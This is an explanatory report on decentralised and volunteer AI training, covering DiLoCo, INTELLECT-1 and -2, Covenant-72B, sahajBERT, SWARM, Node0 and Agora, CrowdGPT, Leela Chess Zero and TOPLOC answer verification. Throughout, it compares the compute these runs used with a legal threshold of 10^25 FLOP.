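In streaming synchronisation, the replicas divide the model into fragments, exchange one at a time, and keep training while the data travels. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, they might exchange the first after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. Streaming alone doesn't reduce the total amount of data, but it lowers the peak bandwidth and the time chips spend waiting. Together with 4-bit numbers and long gaps between exchanges, it cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared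 with ordinary training. In the 2025 simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept the chips computing 95% of the time for models of up to 100 billion parameters. The extra copies of the weights take up to 66% more memory, although most of that can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

The savings from synchronising less often and compressing each update multiply. INTELLECT-1's 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers reduced traffic 400-fold, and Covenant-72B's 30 inner steps and 146-fold compression reduced it about 4,400-fold. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralised training soon, but warns that nobody has tested many of these methods at scale or in combination. This conclusion seems fair for participants with server-grade connections, like those in the large runs so far.

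### INTELLECT-1

The startup Prime Intellect ran the first large public test of DiLoCo in October and November 2024, training the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals contributed machines, in five countries on three continents. Each node was a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The run began with four nodes and peaked at 14, or 112 GPUs.

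The eight GPUs in a node shared one replica over their fast internal links, and the nodes used DiLoCo between them over the internet. Each round had 100 inner steps and took about 38 minutes. The exchange that followed took longer the further apart the nodes were:

| Location of the nodes | Median synchronisation time | Share of time spent computing | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No communication (baseline) | – | 100% | 43.3% |
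| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The nodes passed their data around in a ring, so one slow link held up all of them. Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring them and rearranging the ring to avoid the slowest.

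Every node sent a signal every two seconds to show that it was still running, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. A new node had to download the current model and optimiser state from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the other nodes paused. The team had tried letting the others continue, but the loss jumped slightly when the new node started work. Pausing was tolerable because nodes joined only every few days, whereas Folding@home gained a device about every eight seconds in early 2020.

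The run continued when nodes left one at a time, but when 4 of the 12 nodes dropped out together, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta trained conventionally on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 78.2%. That is a little disappointing for a 10-billion-parameter model, but its training data also differed from LLaMA's. Measuring how much of the gap comes from DiLoCo would require training a second INTELLECT-1 on the same text in a single data centre.

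INTELLECT-1 differs from a Folding@home-style volunteer project mainly in its hardware. It used 6×10^22 FLOP over 42 days, an average of 16.5 petaFLOPS, on at most 112 data-centre GPUs. The whole Folding@home network was running at 12.9 native petaFLOPS in October 2025. The comparison overstates INTELLECT-1's advantage because training uses less precise arithmetic, which GPUs do faster, but it shows roughly how much computing a few racks of data-centre chips can do.

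### Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B

Two larger projects followed. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche, a network coordinated by a program on the Solana blockchain instead of a company's server. Its first large run was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model with 20 trillion training tokens planned. Training on all of them would take 4.8×10^24 FLOP, about half the lower legal threshold of 10^25.

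Psyche's machines exchange data after every step, without DiLoCo's long gaps, but they compress it heavily with a method called DeMo. Each machine keeps its own running average of past gradients and converts it into frequencies, much as the JPEG format does with images. It then sends only the strongest components, and in Psyche's version only the sign of each. The machine works on the next step while this data is being sent. New members join between blocks of, for instance, 500 steps. Each participant still needs a server that can train all 40 billion of the model's parameters.

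The largest of these models, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). That makes 4.8×10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's total and about a twentieth of the lower threshold. It ran on Templar, a network that anyone could join without permission if they had at least eight B200s, an Nvidia data-centre chip newer than the H100. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication.

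Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on the three internet-trained models and on two that companies had trained in ordinary clusters:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where it trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% | 80.6% |
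| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Cluster | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Cluster | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The checkpoint had been trained on only 6% of the planned text, and Lidin and colleagues described the run as still in progress in March 2026. Nous Research had also chosen the data to represent human writing broadly, not to raise test scores. The compression is a less likely cause, because *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that a variant of DeMo reached a similar loss to training with full synchronisation.

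Covenant-72B's result is much stronger. The model was trained over the internet and roughly matched LLaMA-2, a cluster-trained model of the same size that had seen nearly twice as much text. However, its lead on MMLU owes a lot to the final 14 billion tokens of more carefully selected data, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is far from training a frontier model.

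Because anyone could take part, a validator program tested samples of the submitted updates by checking whether they lowered the model's loss. It also checked whether an update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on random text, which made it harder to copy someone else's work. Participants earned rewards for useful work, so they were not strictly volunteers. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them.

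The system never used more than 20 updates in a round, and two calculations suggest why this design wouldn't stretch to thousands. The first concerns data transfer. By the compression formula, each update is about 2 GB, and every participant downloads all the selected ones. With 10,000 participants, that would be 20 terabytes per person per round. A central server could add up the updates first, but then the server would have to receive the 20 terabytes. (Even the smaller version is a little puzzling. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, at which 2 GB takes about 145 seconds, twice the reported pause. Some of the transfer probably overlapped with computing, or the connections were faster.)

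Each INTELLECT-1 participant processed about 12 million tokens per round. With 10,000 participants, one round would use 118 billion tokens, and the entire 1.1-trillion-token run would end after nine outer steps instead of about 6,000. Smaller batches or shorter rounds would allow more outer steps but would require more frequent communication.

### Slow machines and failures

In versions of DiLoCo that wait for every replica, the slowest one sets the pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a version that doesn't wait for all of them. A central synchroniser merges one fragment of the model at a time and needs only a minimum number of replicas to do so, which was one in most of the experiments. It then waits a little longer for others, but only as long as this doesn't hold up training. Replicas that have processed more text count for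 more in the average. A replica that drops out picks up the current weights when it returns.

The researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that on average one failed every 26 seconds. With eight replicas, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could also adapt to failures. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions did about as well on text benchmarks as a conventionally trained one.

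The short wait made a large difference to test scores. In a test with two generations of Google's AI chips, the slowest replicas ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. The average score on image-related tests was 37.6% when the system waited for all eight replicas, 25.7% when it merged as soon as one was ready, and 37.0% when it added the short wait.

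*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model outside the simulator, across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This demonstrates training between distant data centres, but it is weaker evidence about volunteer networks, because every replica was a group of data-centre chips belonging to one company, and the speeds of home graphics cards can differ by a factor of ten or more.

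When machines differ more in speed, late results become a problem again. *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that when machines run at different speeds and train on different kinds of text, parts of a late update can point against the direction the shared model is now moving. It compares each part of the update with the model's recent direction, keeps the parts that agree and adjusts those that conflict. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) instead makes the outer optimiser account for an update's age.

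## sahajBERT, Node0 and CrowdGPT: pretraining on volunteers' own machines

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B required each participant to bring a server with eight data-centre GPUs, which almost nobody has at home. Three other projects, sahajBERT (2021), Node0 (2025) and CrowdGPT (2026), let people join with a single, much smaller GPU. All three asked the public for help, but the machines that joined were often not home computers, so whether any of these projects counts as a Folding@home for AI depends partly on the hardware its participants used.

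### What fits on one graphics card

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a card's memory limits the size of the model it can train whole. The last column below shows how long a home connection with a 60 Mbit/s upload would take to exchange one full set of 32-bit gradients, allowing equal time for sending and receiving:

| Card memory | Example | Largest model that fits whole | One full exchange |
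| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GB | RTX 4060 | 0.5 billion parameters | 9 minutes |
| 16 GB | RTX 5060 Ti (larger version) | 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 1.5 billion | 27 minutes |

The practical limits are lower, because these sizes leave no memory for activations. Connection speed limits model size at least as much as memory does. Epoch AI calculates that a home user could synchronise at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes without compression.

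*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) describes software that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one 16 GB gaming card, although the memory rule would call for 112 GB. The software uses less precise numbers, recomputes activations and moves data to the computer's ordinary memory, but none of this makes the card's processor faster. *nanochat-d24-base-champion* (Bl4ckd09) reports pretraining a 910-million-parameter model on a single 12 GB card in about 465 hours, or 19 days without a break.

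A volunteer project can therefore choose a model small enough to fit on every volunteer's GPU, as sahajBERT and CrowdGPT did, or split a larger model across several GPUs, as Node0 did.

### sahajBERT: a job for every machine

sahajBERT is a language model for Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few models of its own. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, recruited 40 volunteers to train it, 30 of them Bengali speakers. They chose a design called ALBERT, which uses the same weights again in every layer. The whole model has only 17 million parameters, so a full set of gradients takes up 68 MB, and a home connection can upload it in about nine seconds.

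Their system, DeDLOC, averages gradients at every update, without DiLoCo's long gaps between synchronizations. It handles machines of different speeds by setting a target for the group instead of a quota for each machine. Suppose the target is 5,000 examples per update, and one GPU processes 40 examples per second while another processes 10. If they split the batch equally, the slow GPU needs 250 seconds and the fast one sits idle for most of that time. In DeDLOC, both keep working until the total reaches 5,000, which takes 100 seconds, with the fast GPU processing 4,000 examples and the slow one 1,000.

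The machines also have to add up one another's gradients, and the best machine for that isn't always the one with the best GPU. DeDLOC measures how many examples each machine can process per second, and how fast it can upload and download. It then looks for the division of labour that makes this number as large as possible:

updates per second = the smaller of (examples per second ÷ batch size) and (delivery rate ÷ number of parameters)

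Here "examples per second" is the total for all machines that compute gradients, and "delivery rate" is how many averaged values per second reach the machine that receives them most slowly. A computer with a fast connection and no GPU may use all its bandwidth to add up other people's gradients. Because volunteers come and go, DeDLOC solves the problem again about twice a minute, taking less than 50 milliseconds each time.

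Diskin and colleagues tested this on 16 identical cloud GPUs. When they replaced the fast connections with a mix of 50, 100 and 200 Mbit/s connections, training became about 2.5 times slower. Giving the machines suitable roles then increased the speed by 47%, and adding four computers without GPUs raised the gain to over 60%. With eight more machines working in eight-hour shifts, training reached 74% of its original speed.

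A single failure can ruin an average that includes every machine, and in tests with several hundred volunteers, most updates involved at least one person with network trouble. DeDLOC therefore averages in small groups, so that a failed machine disrupts only its own group. Nine machines, for example, can form three groups of three, average within each group, and then regroup so that every new group has one member from each old one. After the second round, all nine hold the overall average.

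The real run took eight days. Volunteers provided 91 devices, most of them intermittently, with between 15 and 35 usually active at once. The typical device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time and used 6.95 GB of traffic per hour, comparable to high-quality video streaming. Training was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

sahajBERT performed well for its size. It scored 92.0% on a test of sorting Bengali news articles by topic, compared with 90.1% for XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model trained on 500 data-centre GPUs. XLM-R did slightly better on a test of recognising names, scoring 96.5 to sahajBERT's 95.5.

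Volunteers could train sahajBERT on their own computers or free cloud services, with GPUs ranging from the GTX 1060, a gaming card, to the V100. Diskin and colleagues also added 16 rented cloud GPUs, a large share of such a small network. sahajBERT is still the clearest case of unpaid volunteers pretraining a useful language model together, but INTELLECT-1 has almost 600 times as many parameters.

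### Cutting the model into layers

Larger models need to be split across machines. Alexander Long, who founded the startup Pluralis, pointed out in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that a single layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight. Training a layer needs eight times that much memory, or about 16 GB, so a 24 GB card can train one of the model's 80 layers.

This is pipeline parallelism, with home computers as the stages. Activations pass from one machine to the next until the last one computes the loss, and then their gradients travel back along the same route. The machines can't go hundreds of steps without communicating, as they do in DiLoCo, because each one needs the previous one's output before it can start its part.

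As a model's layers get larger, the arithmetic grows faster than the traffic between machines. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic per token but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the same GPU spends twice as long computing for every megabyte it sends.

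Ryabinin and colleagues measured how busy this kept V100 GPUs connected at 500 Mbit/s:

| Layers the size of those in | Width | GPU busy, no added delay | GPU busy, 100 ms round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| BERT "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 82.1% | 60.2% |

The delay between computers on different continents is about 100 milliseconds. But the law helps less than the table suggests, because wider layers also need more memory. One GPT-3 layer has about 1.8 billion parameters and needs 29 GB of memory to train, more than an RTX 4090 has. Faster GPUs also finish each piece sooner, so they need more bandwidth to stay busy.

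In a pipeline, one missing machine stops everything. SWARM avoids this by giving several machines a copy of each stage. A separate program called a trainer, which needs no GPU, chooses a route through the stages for each piece of text. It keeps a running total of the processing time each machine has used and picks the machine with the lowest total, so a GPU that is twice as fast gets twice as many pieces. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer avoids it for a few minutes and sends the piece to another copy of the same stage.

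Departures can also leave one stage short of machines while another has too many. Every five minutes, SWARM can move a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads the new stage's weights. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of real arrivals and departures. With the moves, the network ran at 95.8% of the best possible speed, compared with 82.7% without them. By the last hour, the figures were 88.9% with the moves and 45.4% without.

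They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters for about four weeks on 400 low-power T4 GPUs, and it learned about as well as it did with ordinary training on 128 much faster GPUs. The T4s were in rented cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time, so the test included machines dropping out but not home internet connections. Even with 8-bit compression and layers that shared weights, keeping a T4 fully busy required an upload speed of about 318 Mbit/s, five times that of a typical home.

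### Compressing the activations

Pluralis tackled the remaining traffic. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, James Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a width of about 4,000 that processes about 4,000 tokens at once. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one piece of text come to 67 MB, which takes about five seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. With 32 layers split across 32 machines, a single forward pass would take about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of passes.

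Rounding the activations is risky because each layer works on the previous layer's output, so errors build up. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids rounding by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds something to every token's list of numbers. The method limits these additions to combinations of a few fixed patterns, which every machine has in advance.

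Suppose each token has three numbers and starts as (1, 0, 2), and that the layers can add only multiples of the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8). After several layers the token has become (4, 0, 6). The sender subtracts the starting values to get (3, 0, 4), which is exactly 5 times the pattern, and sends the number 5. The next machine multiplies the pattern by 5, looks up the token's starting values and adds the two to recover (4, 0, 6). In symbols, with X for the activations, T for the starting values and U for the table of patterns:

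sent = (X − T) × U

recovered = sent × Uᵀ + T = X

The same trick works for the gradients sent back to the earlier layers. Those layers can change the activations only along the permitted patterns, so the rest of the gradient would not affect their updates.

In a real model, about 41 numbers per token can replace 4,096, which shrinks the 67 MB to 0.67 MB and the five seconds to about 0.05. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that models trained over 80 Mbit/s connections learned as well as models trained over 100 Gbit/s ones, and that an 8-billion-parameter model split across four regions matched its data-centre baseline.

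The compression loses no information, but the restriction might harm the model by giving it less freedom. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the harm is small because ordinary models drift towards a few patterns anyway as they train. Almost all the evidence comes from Pluralis, but Snewin mentions a successful outside replication with 1 billion parameters.

### Node0 and the machines that joined it

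In September 2025 Pluralis opened a run called Node0 to the public, combining SWARM's routing with the compressed activations. Its instructions, *node0*, invited anyone with a 16 GB consumer GPU to take part. The model had 7.5 billion parameters, about five times as many as a 24 GB card could hold during training, and trained on 36 billion tokens in a little over three weeks. The loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. Training used about 6 × 7.5×10^9 × 3.6×10^10 = 1.6×10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the lower legal threshold of 10^25.

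Snewin counts 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, an average of over five each, so at least some participants contributed far more than a single gaming PC. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the machines in its public runs as a mixture of home GPUs, instances from large cloud companies, and machines from small operators who rent out GPUs through online marketplaces, but it doesn't give the share of each. Many of Node0's participants had connections slower than 100 Mbit/s, which is consistent with at least some of them being at home.

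The GPUs in the run varied widely in speed. A T4 took 0.25 to 0.35 seconds to process a batch that an RTX 3090 finished in 0.04 to 0.07. SWARM originally sent work to new machines first to measure their speed. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving therefore held back the entire network, so Pluralis moved newcomers to the end of the queue.

Dropouts did more lasting damage. Machines that hold copies of the same stage have to average their gradients. If three machines each average a third of the gradients and one disappears halfway through, the other two can finish only two-thirds of the averaging, and they start the next step with slightly different weights. In Node0 this happened constantly, and some machines managed to average with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let training continue anyway and had the copies average a small sample of their weights after every five updates to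 reduce the differences.

Joining also took a long time on a slow connection. A new machine first had to download the weights and optimiser state for its layers, and each layer's 2.4 GB takes more than three minutes at 100 Mbit/s. If the machine fell more than five updates behind during the download, it had to start again.

### What the larger successor required

Pluralis ran a bigger version from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and used 3.08×10^22 FLOP. This is about half of INTELLECT-1's total and roughly a 325th of the lower threshold. The run delivered 63% as many tokens per unit of GPU speed as an H100 cluster, which is impressive given that outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. (A later 13-billion-parameter test, in September 2026, covered only 62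 billion tokens.)

The entry requirements were much higher than Node0's. Participants needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM and a 200 Mbit/s download speed. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine might have to send and receive at least 113 Mbit/s at busy moments, even with the activations compressed a hundredfold. In their simulations, many more averaging rounds failed at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200 Mbit/s.

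They describe the 330 outside machines as predominantly consumer GPUs, but most were probably servers with consumer cards in them, either rented or run as a business. An RTX 4090 or 5090 was in 55% of the machines, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. The typical machine had a 703 Mbit/s download speed and 504 GB of RAM, while gaming PCs usually have 16 to 64 GB.

Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It cut the model into seven stages and ran the first and last on its own machines, which provided 30% of the network's total speed. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those twenty were as fast as the machines in the first and last stages, Pluralis provided more than half of the network's computing power. Only its own machines averaged the weights, because an outsider who left partway through would have spoiled the result for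 everyone.

With these precautions, when a large group of participants left at once about two-thirds of the way through training, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand updates. In smaller tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training still worked when machines differed in speed by a factor of ten, but it went worse when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in averaging.

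Casual volunteers would have struggled to contribute. A computer joining the run usually had outdated weights, so it only received corrections for the first 400 updates, then processed text for another 100 without its weights counting in the average. At the run's normal speed of 170,000 tokens per second, an update took about 49 seconds, so this warm-up lasted nearly seven hours. Someone who lent a computer overnight would have had to switch it off soon after it became useful, whereas a Folding@home volunteer can return a finished work unit overnight.

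Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in, mostly because Pluralis admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time. Adding more copies of a stage would have increased the risk of their weights drifting apart. Even if a project using this design recruited thousands of volunteers, nobody has yet shown that it could use them all at once.

### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is closer to Folding@home in spirit, with a downloadable client and a shared model that anyone can help train. The model card, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, lists 657,787,392 parameters. One line puts the number at about 502 million instead, but the listed layers and vocabulary add up exactly to the larger figure. (The smaller one would fit the same layers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries instead of 151,669, so it may be left over from an earlier version.)

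By the memory rule, the model needs 10.5 GB before activations. That could fit on a 12 GB or 16 GB card, but not on an 8 GB one unless the client uses some of the tricks described above. The model card doesn't list the hardware volunteers have used.

On 2 December 2026, when a rush of new users had crashed the project's server, the reported total was 15.6 billion tokens. The model card has no token count to compare this with. If the number is right, the training compute so far is:

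6 × 6.57×10^8 × 1.56×10^10 ≈ 6×10^19 FLOP

This is about 1/160,000 of 10^25. A single A100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the same work in less than six days.

More volunteers alone wouldn't close that gap. At 24 tokens per parameter, CrowdGPT has already used a normal amount of text for its size. Training a model of the same size with 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.5 quadrillion tokens, some 170 times as many as there are in FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Even a model that filled a 24 GB graphics card would need more than 70 times as many tokens as FineWeb contains. A volunteer run that crossed the threshold would therefore almost certainly have to split its model between machines, as Node0 did, or keep most of it outside the graphics card's memory.

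## Leela Chess Zero and INTELLECT-2: volunteers who return games and answers

The projects covered so far tried to spread pretraining across many machines, which all help to update the same weights. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, such as playing chess or solving maths problems. The attempts don't depend on each other, so volunteers' computers can run them separately and send back only the results, much as they do with work units in a protein simulation.

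### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program whose neural network learns from games that volunteers' computers play. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott started it by adapting Leela Zero, a Go program. Leela Chess Zero follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

LCZero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes the training cycle. The network starts with random weights and only the rules of chess. A volunteer's computer downloads the current network, has it play both sides of a game, and uploads the game. After collecting a batch of games (32,000 in late 2018), the server trains the network to predict the winning moves and the winning side more accurately. It then publishes the new weights, and the volunteers start again. The early moves are close to random, but the network can still learn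 from these games because each one ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

Playing the games takes far more computing than training on them, so the volunteers do most of the computing. A game that arrives late does little harm because it is still a real game with a real result, even though an older and slightly weaker network played it.

The project's first series of strong networks used about 52 million games. That series had nearly stopped improving in August 2018, when the developers began a new one from scratch, and by October the project's best networks were playing in competitions between chess programs. Leela's volunteers needed months to play roughly as many games as AlphaZero, which had played 44 million in a few hours on DeepMind's hardware.

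In KataGo, a similar project for Go, 1,385 people uploaded 93.4 million training games between November 2020 and April 2026. But only 51 people contributed in the most recent week, and one of them supplied 60% of that week's games. An outside researcher trained KataGo's strongest rated network at the time, with a company's sponsorship and mostly on the project's public data, including the volunteers' games.

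### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

In spring 2025 Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, tried the same division of labour on a language model. It didn't train the model from scratch. It started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, and tried to improve it on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming tasks. As Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe it, each training step went roughly like this:

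1. Outside machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all.
2. Software marked each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program had to pass every test to count as right.
3. The system compared each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average mark is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, a right answer then gets an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
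4. Prime Intellect's own cluster adjusted the weights to make the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely.
5. The cluster sent out the new weights.

Answers also lost 0.0003 of a mark for each token by which they missed a requested length, so one that ran 1,000 tokens over lost 0.3 of a mark.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and that problem contributes nothing to training. The system discarded such groups and kept the outside machines working until it had a full batch of useful ones. The method therefore has to start from a pretrained model. Two chess players moving at random will still produce a winner, but a language model with random weights would get practically every maths problem wrong, leaving no better answers to reinforce.

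### Answers from slightly old weights

In the ordinary, synchronous version, the machines generate answers, wait for the trainer to update the model, then download the updated model and continue. INTELLECT-2 used an asynchronous version. The outside machines kept generating answers with weights at least two training steps old while the trainer worked on earlier answers.

In the main run, sending the 62 GB of weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average. About 29 minutes later, the trainer had enough new, checked answers, and training on them took 21 minutes. If the stages had run one after another, each step would have taken 64 minutes, and the trainer would have been idle for two-thirds of that time. Because the stages overlapped, the trainer was busy almost continuously.

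Training on answers from old weights seems to do surprisingly little harm, since a correct proof is correct whichever version of the model wrote it. Before the INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers from weights up to four steps old, and its rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training.

The traffic also suits home connections better than DiLoCo's does, because nearly all of it is downloading. A volunteer uploads only about 0.1 MB for a 10,000-token answer, including the data for checking it. But downloading the 62 GB model at 100 Mbit/s takes 83 minutes, by which time the trainer would be three or four steps ahead. That is close to the longest delay Jaghouar and colleagues tested, and their relay servers kept only the latest five versions of the model.

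### The machines behind INTELLECT-2

A machine that only generates answers doesn't have to store gradients or optimiser state, so it needs about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that means 64 GB instead of 512 GB. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, gives a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards and 96 GB of total GPU memory as an example of sufficient hardware. Few people have such a machine at home, though it is much cheaper than a server with eight H100s.

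Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-2's network at more than 800 nodes, which probably belonged to a small number of people. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI*, counted 18 distinct contributors early in the run. The technical report also thanks 18 by name or username, at least two of whom seem to be on Prime Intellect's staff. Some of the contributors' machines were full H100 servers, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many had consumer cards.

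The INTELLECT-2 paper says that generating answers took about four times as much compute as training on them (4.5 times on average in the two main experiments). If so, the outside machines did roughly four-fifths of the work. The figure is a little hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on it. By those estimates, a ratio of 4.5 would mean generating 13 or 14 tokens for each one the trainer used. Discarding useless groups of answers could account for some of that. The ratio may also partly reflect GPU time rather than operations, because, as Epoch AI explains, a GPU that generates text spends much of its time moving data in memory instead of calculating.

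Jaghouar and colleagues don't give a total for the compute, but a rough upper estimate is 3.5×10^22 FLOP. This assumes that the answers averaged 10,000 tokens and that the trainer finished a step every 25 minutes for the full two weeks of experiments. Training would then have taken about 6×10^21 FLOP, and generation 4.5 times as much. The total is a little over half of INTELLECT-1's and about 1/300 of the lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on a modest 20 tokens per parameter would take over three times this total.

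### Whether the model improved

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-2 with the model it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

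They describe this as an improvement in maths and coding. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested both models and found "no meaningful improvement". AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 2.2-point gain is worth less than one question. In the paper's tests of nine smaller models, changing only the random seed shifted AIME 2024 scores by several points or more.

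Their interpretation is consistent with the table, where the largest gain is on the noisiest test and nearly disappears on the 2025 version of the same competition.

The reason for the small gain is less clear. Prime Intellect conceded in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that large gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues note that either the decentralised procedure or wider problems with reinforcement learning on language models could be at fault. The wider problems look like the better explanation, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many models trained with reinforcement learning in ordinary clusters had also barely improved.

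More volunteers might not have helped. In smaller trial runs, the model's choice of words became steadily more random after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. One cause of instability was that nothing limited how strongly a wrong answer could push the weights. A right answer's contribution to the training objective had a ceiling, but a token in an answer with an advantage of −0.25 contributed −25 if it became 100 times as likely as before. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the multiple at 4, which reduces the −25 to −1. This and other limits delayed the collapse but didn't remove the underlying problem.

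Prime Intellect's next model did much better. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports 90.8% on AIME 2024 and higher scores on every test than GLM-4.5 Air, which another company built on the same base model. But Prime Intellect trained its model in a centralised setting, so the results are evidence for the training software and the better base model, and only indirectly for volunteer training.

Volunteers' answers may be more useful as ordinary training data than for reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a larger model's worked answers improved it more reliably than reinforcement learning did. Prime Intellect had already collected two million such answers from DeepSeek-R1 in a collaborative project called SYNTHETIC-1. Because the larger model's weights never change, contributors download them only once, and their answers remain useful even if they arrive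 late. Of the work described in this section, generating these answers is the most like a protein simulation in how easily it can be divided among volunteers. However, it requires a larger model that someone has already trained.

### How the trainer checks an answer

Anyone could join INTELLECT-2, so a contributor might have saved money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as QwQ-32B's. Prime Intellect guarded against this with a method that *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced for this kind of problem.

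For each token a model generates, its last layer produces a long list of numbers. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine takes the 128 largest numbers and their positions in the list, and finds a polynomial that passes through all of these points. With only two points, a value of 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, the polynomial would be the line y = 2x + 3, and the machine would send only the 2 and the 3. With 128 points, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.

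A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the numbers. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together, while a model writing an answer has to produce them one at a time. The comparison allows small differences, and it uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In the experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even when the two machines had different GPUs. A strict cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to produce.

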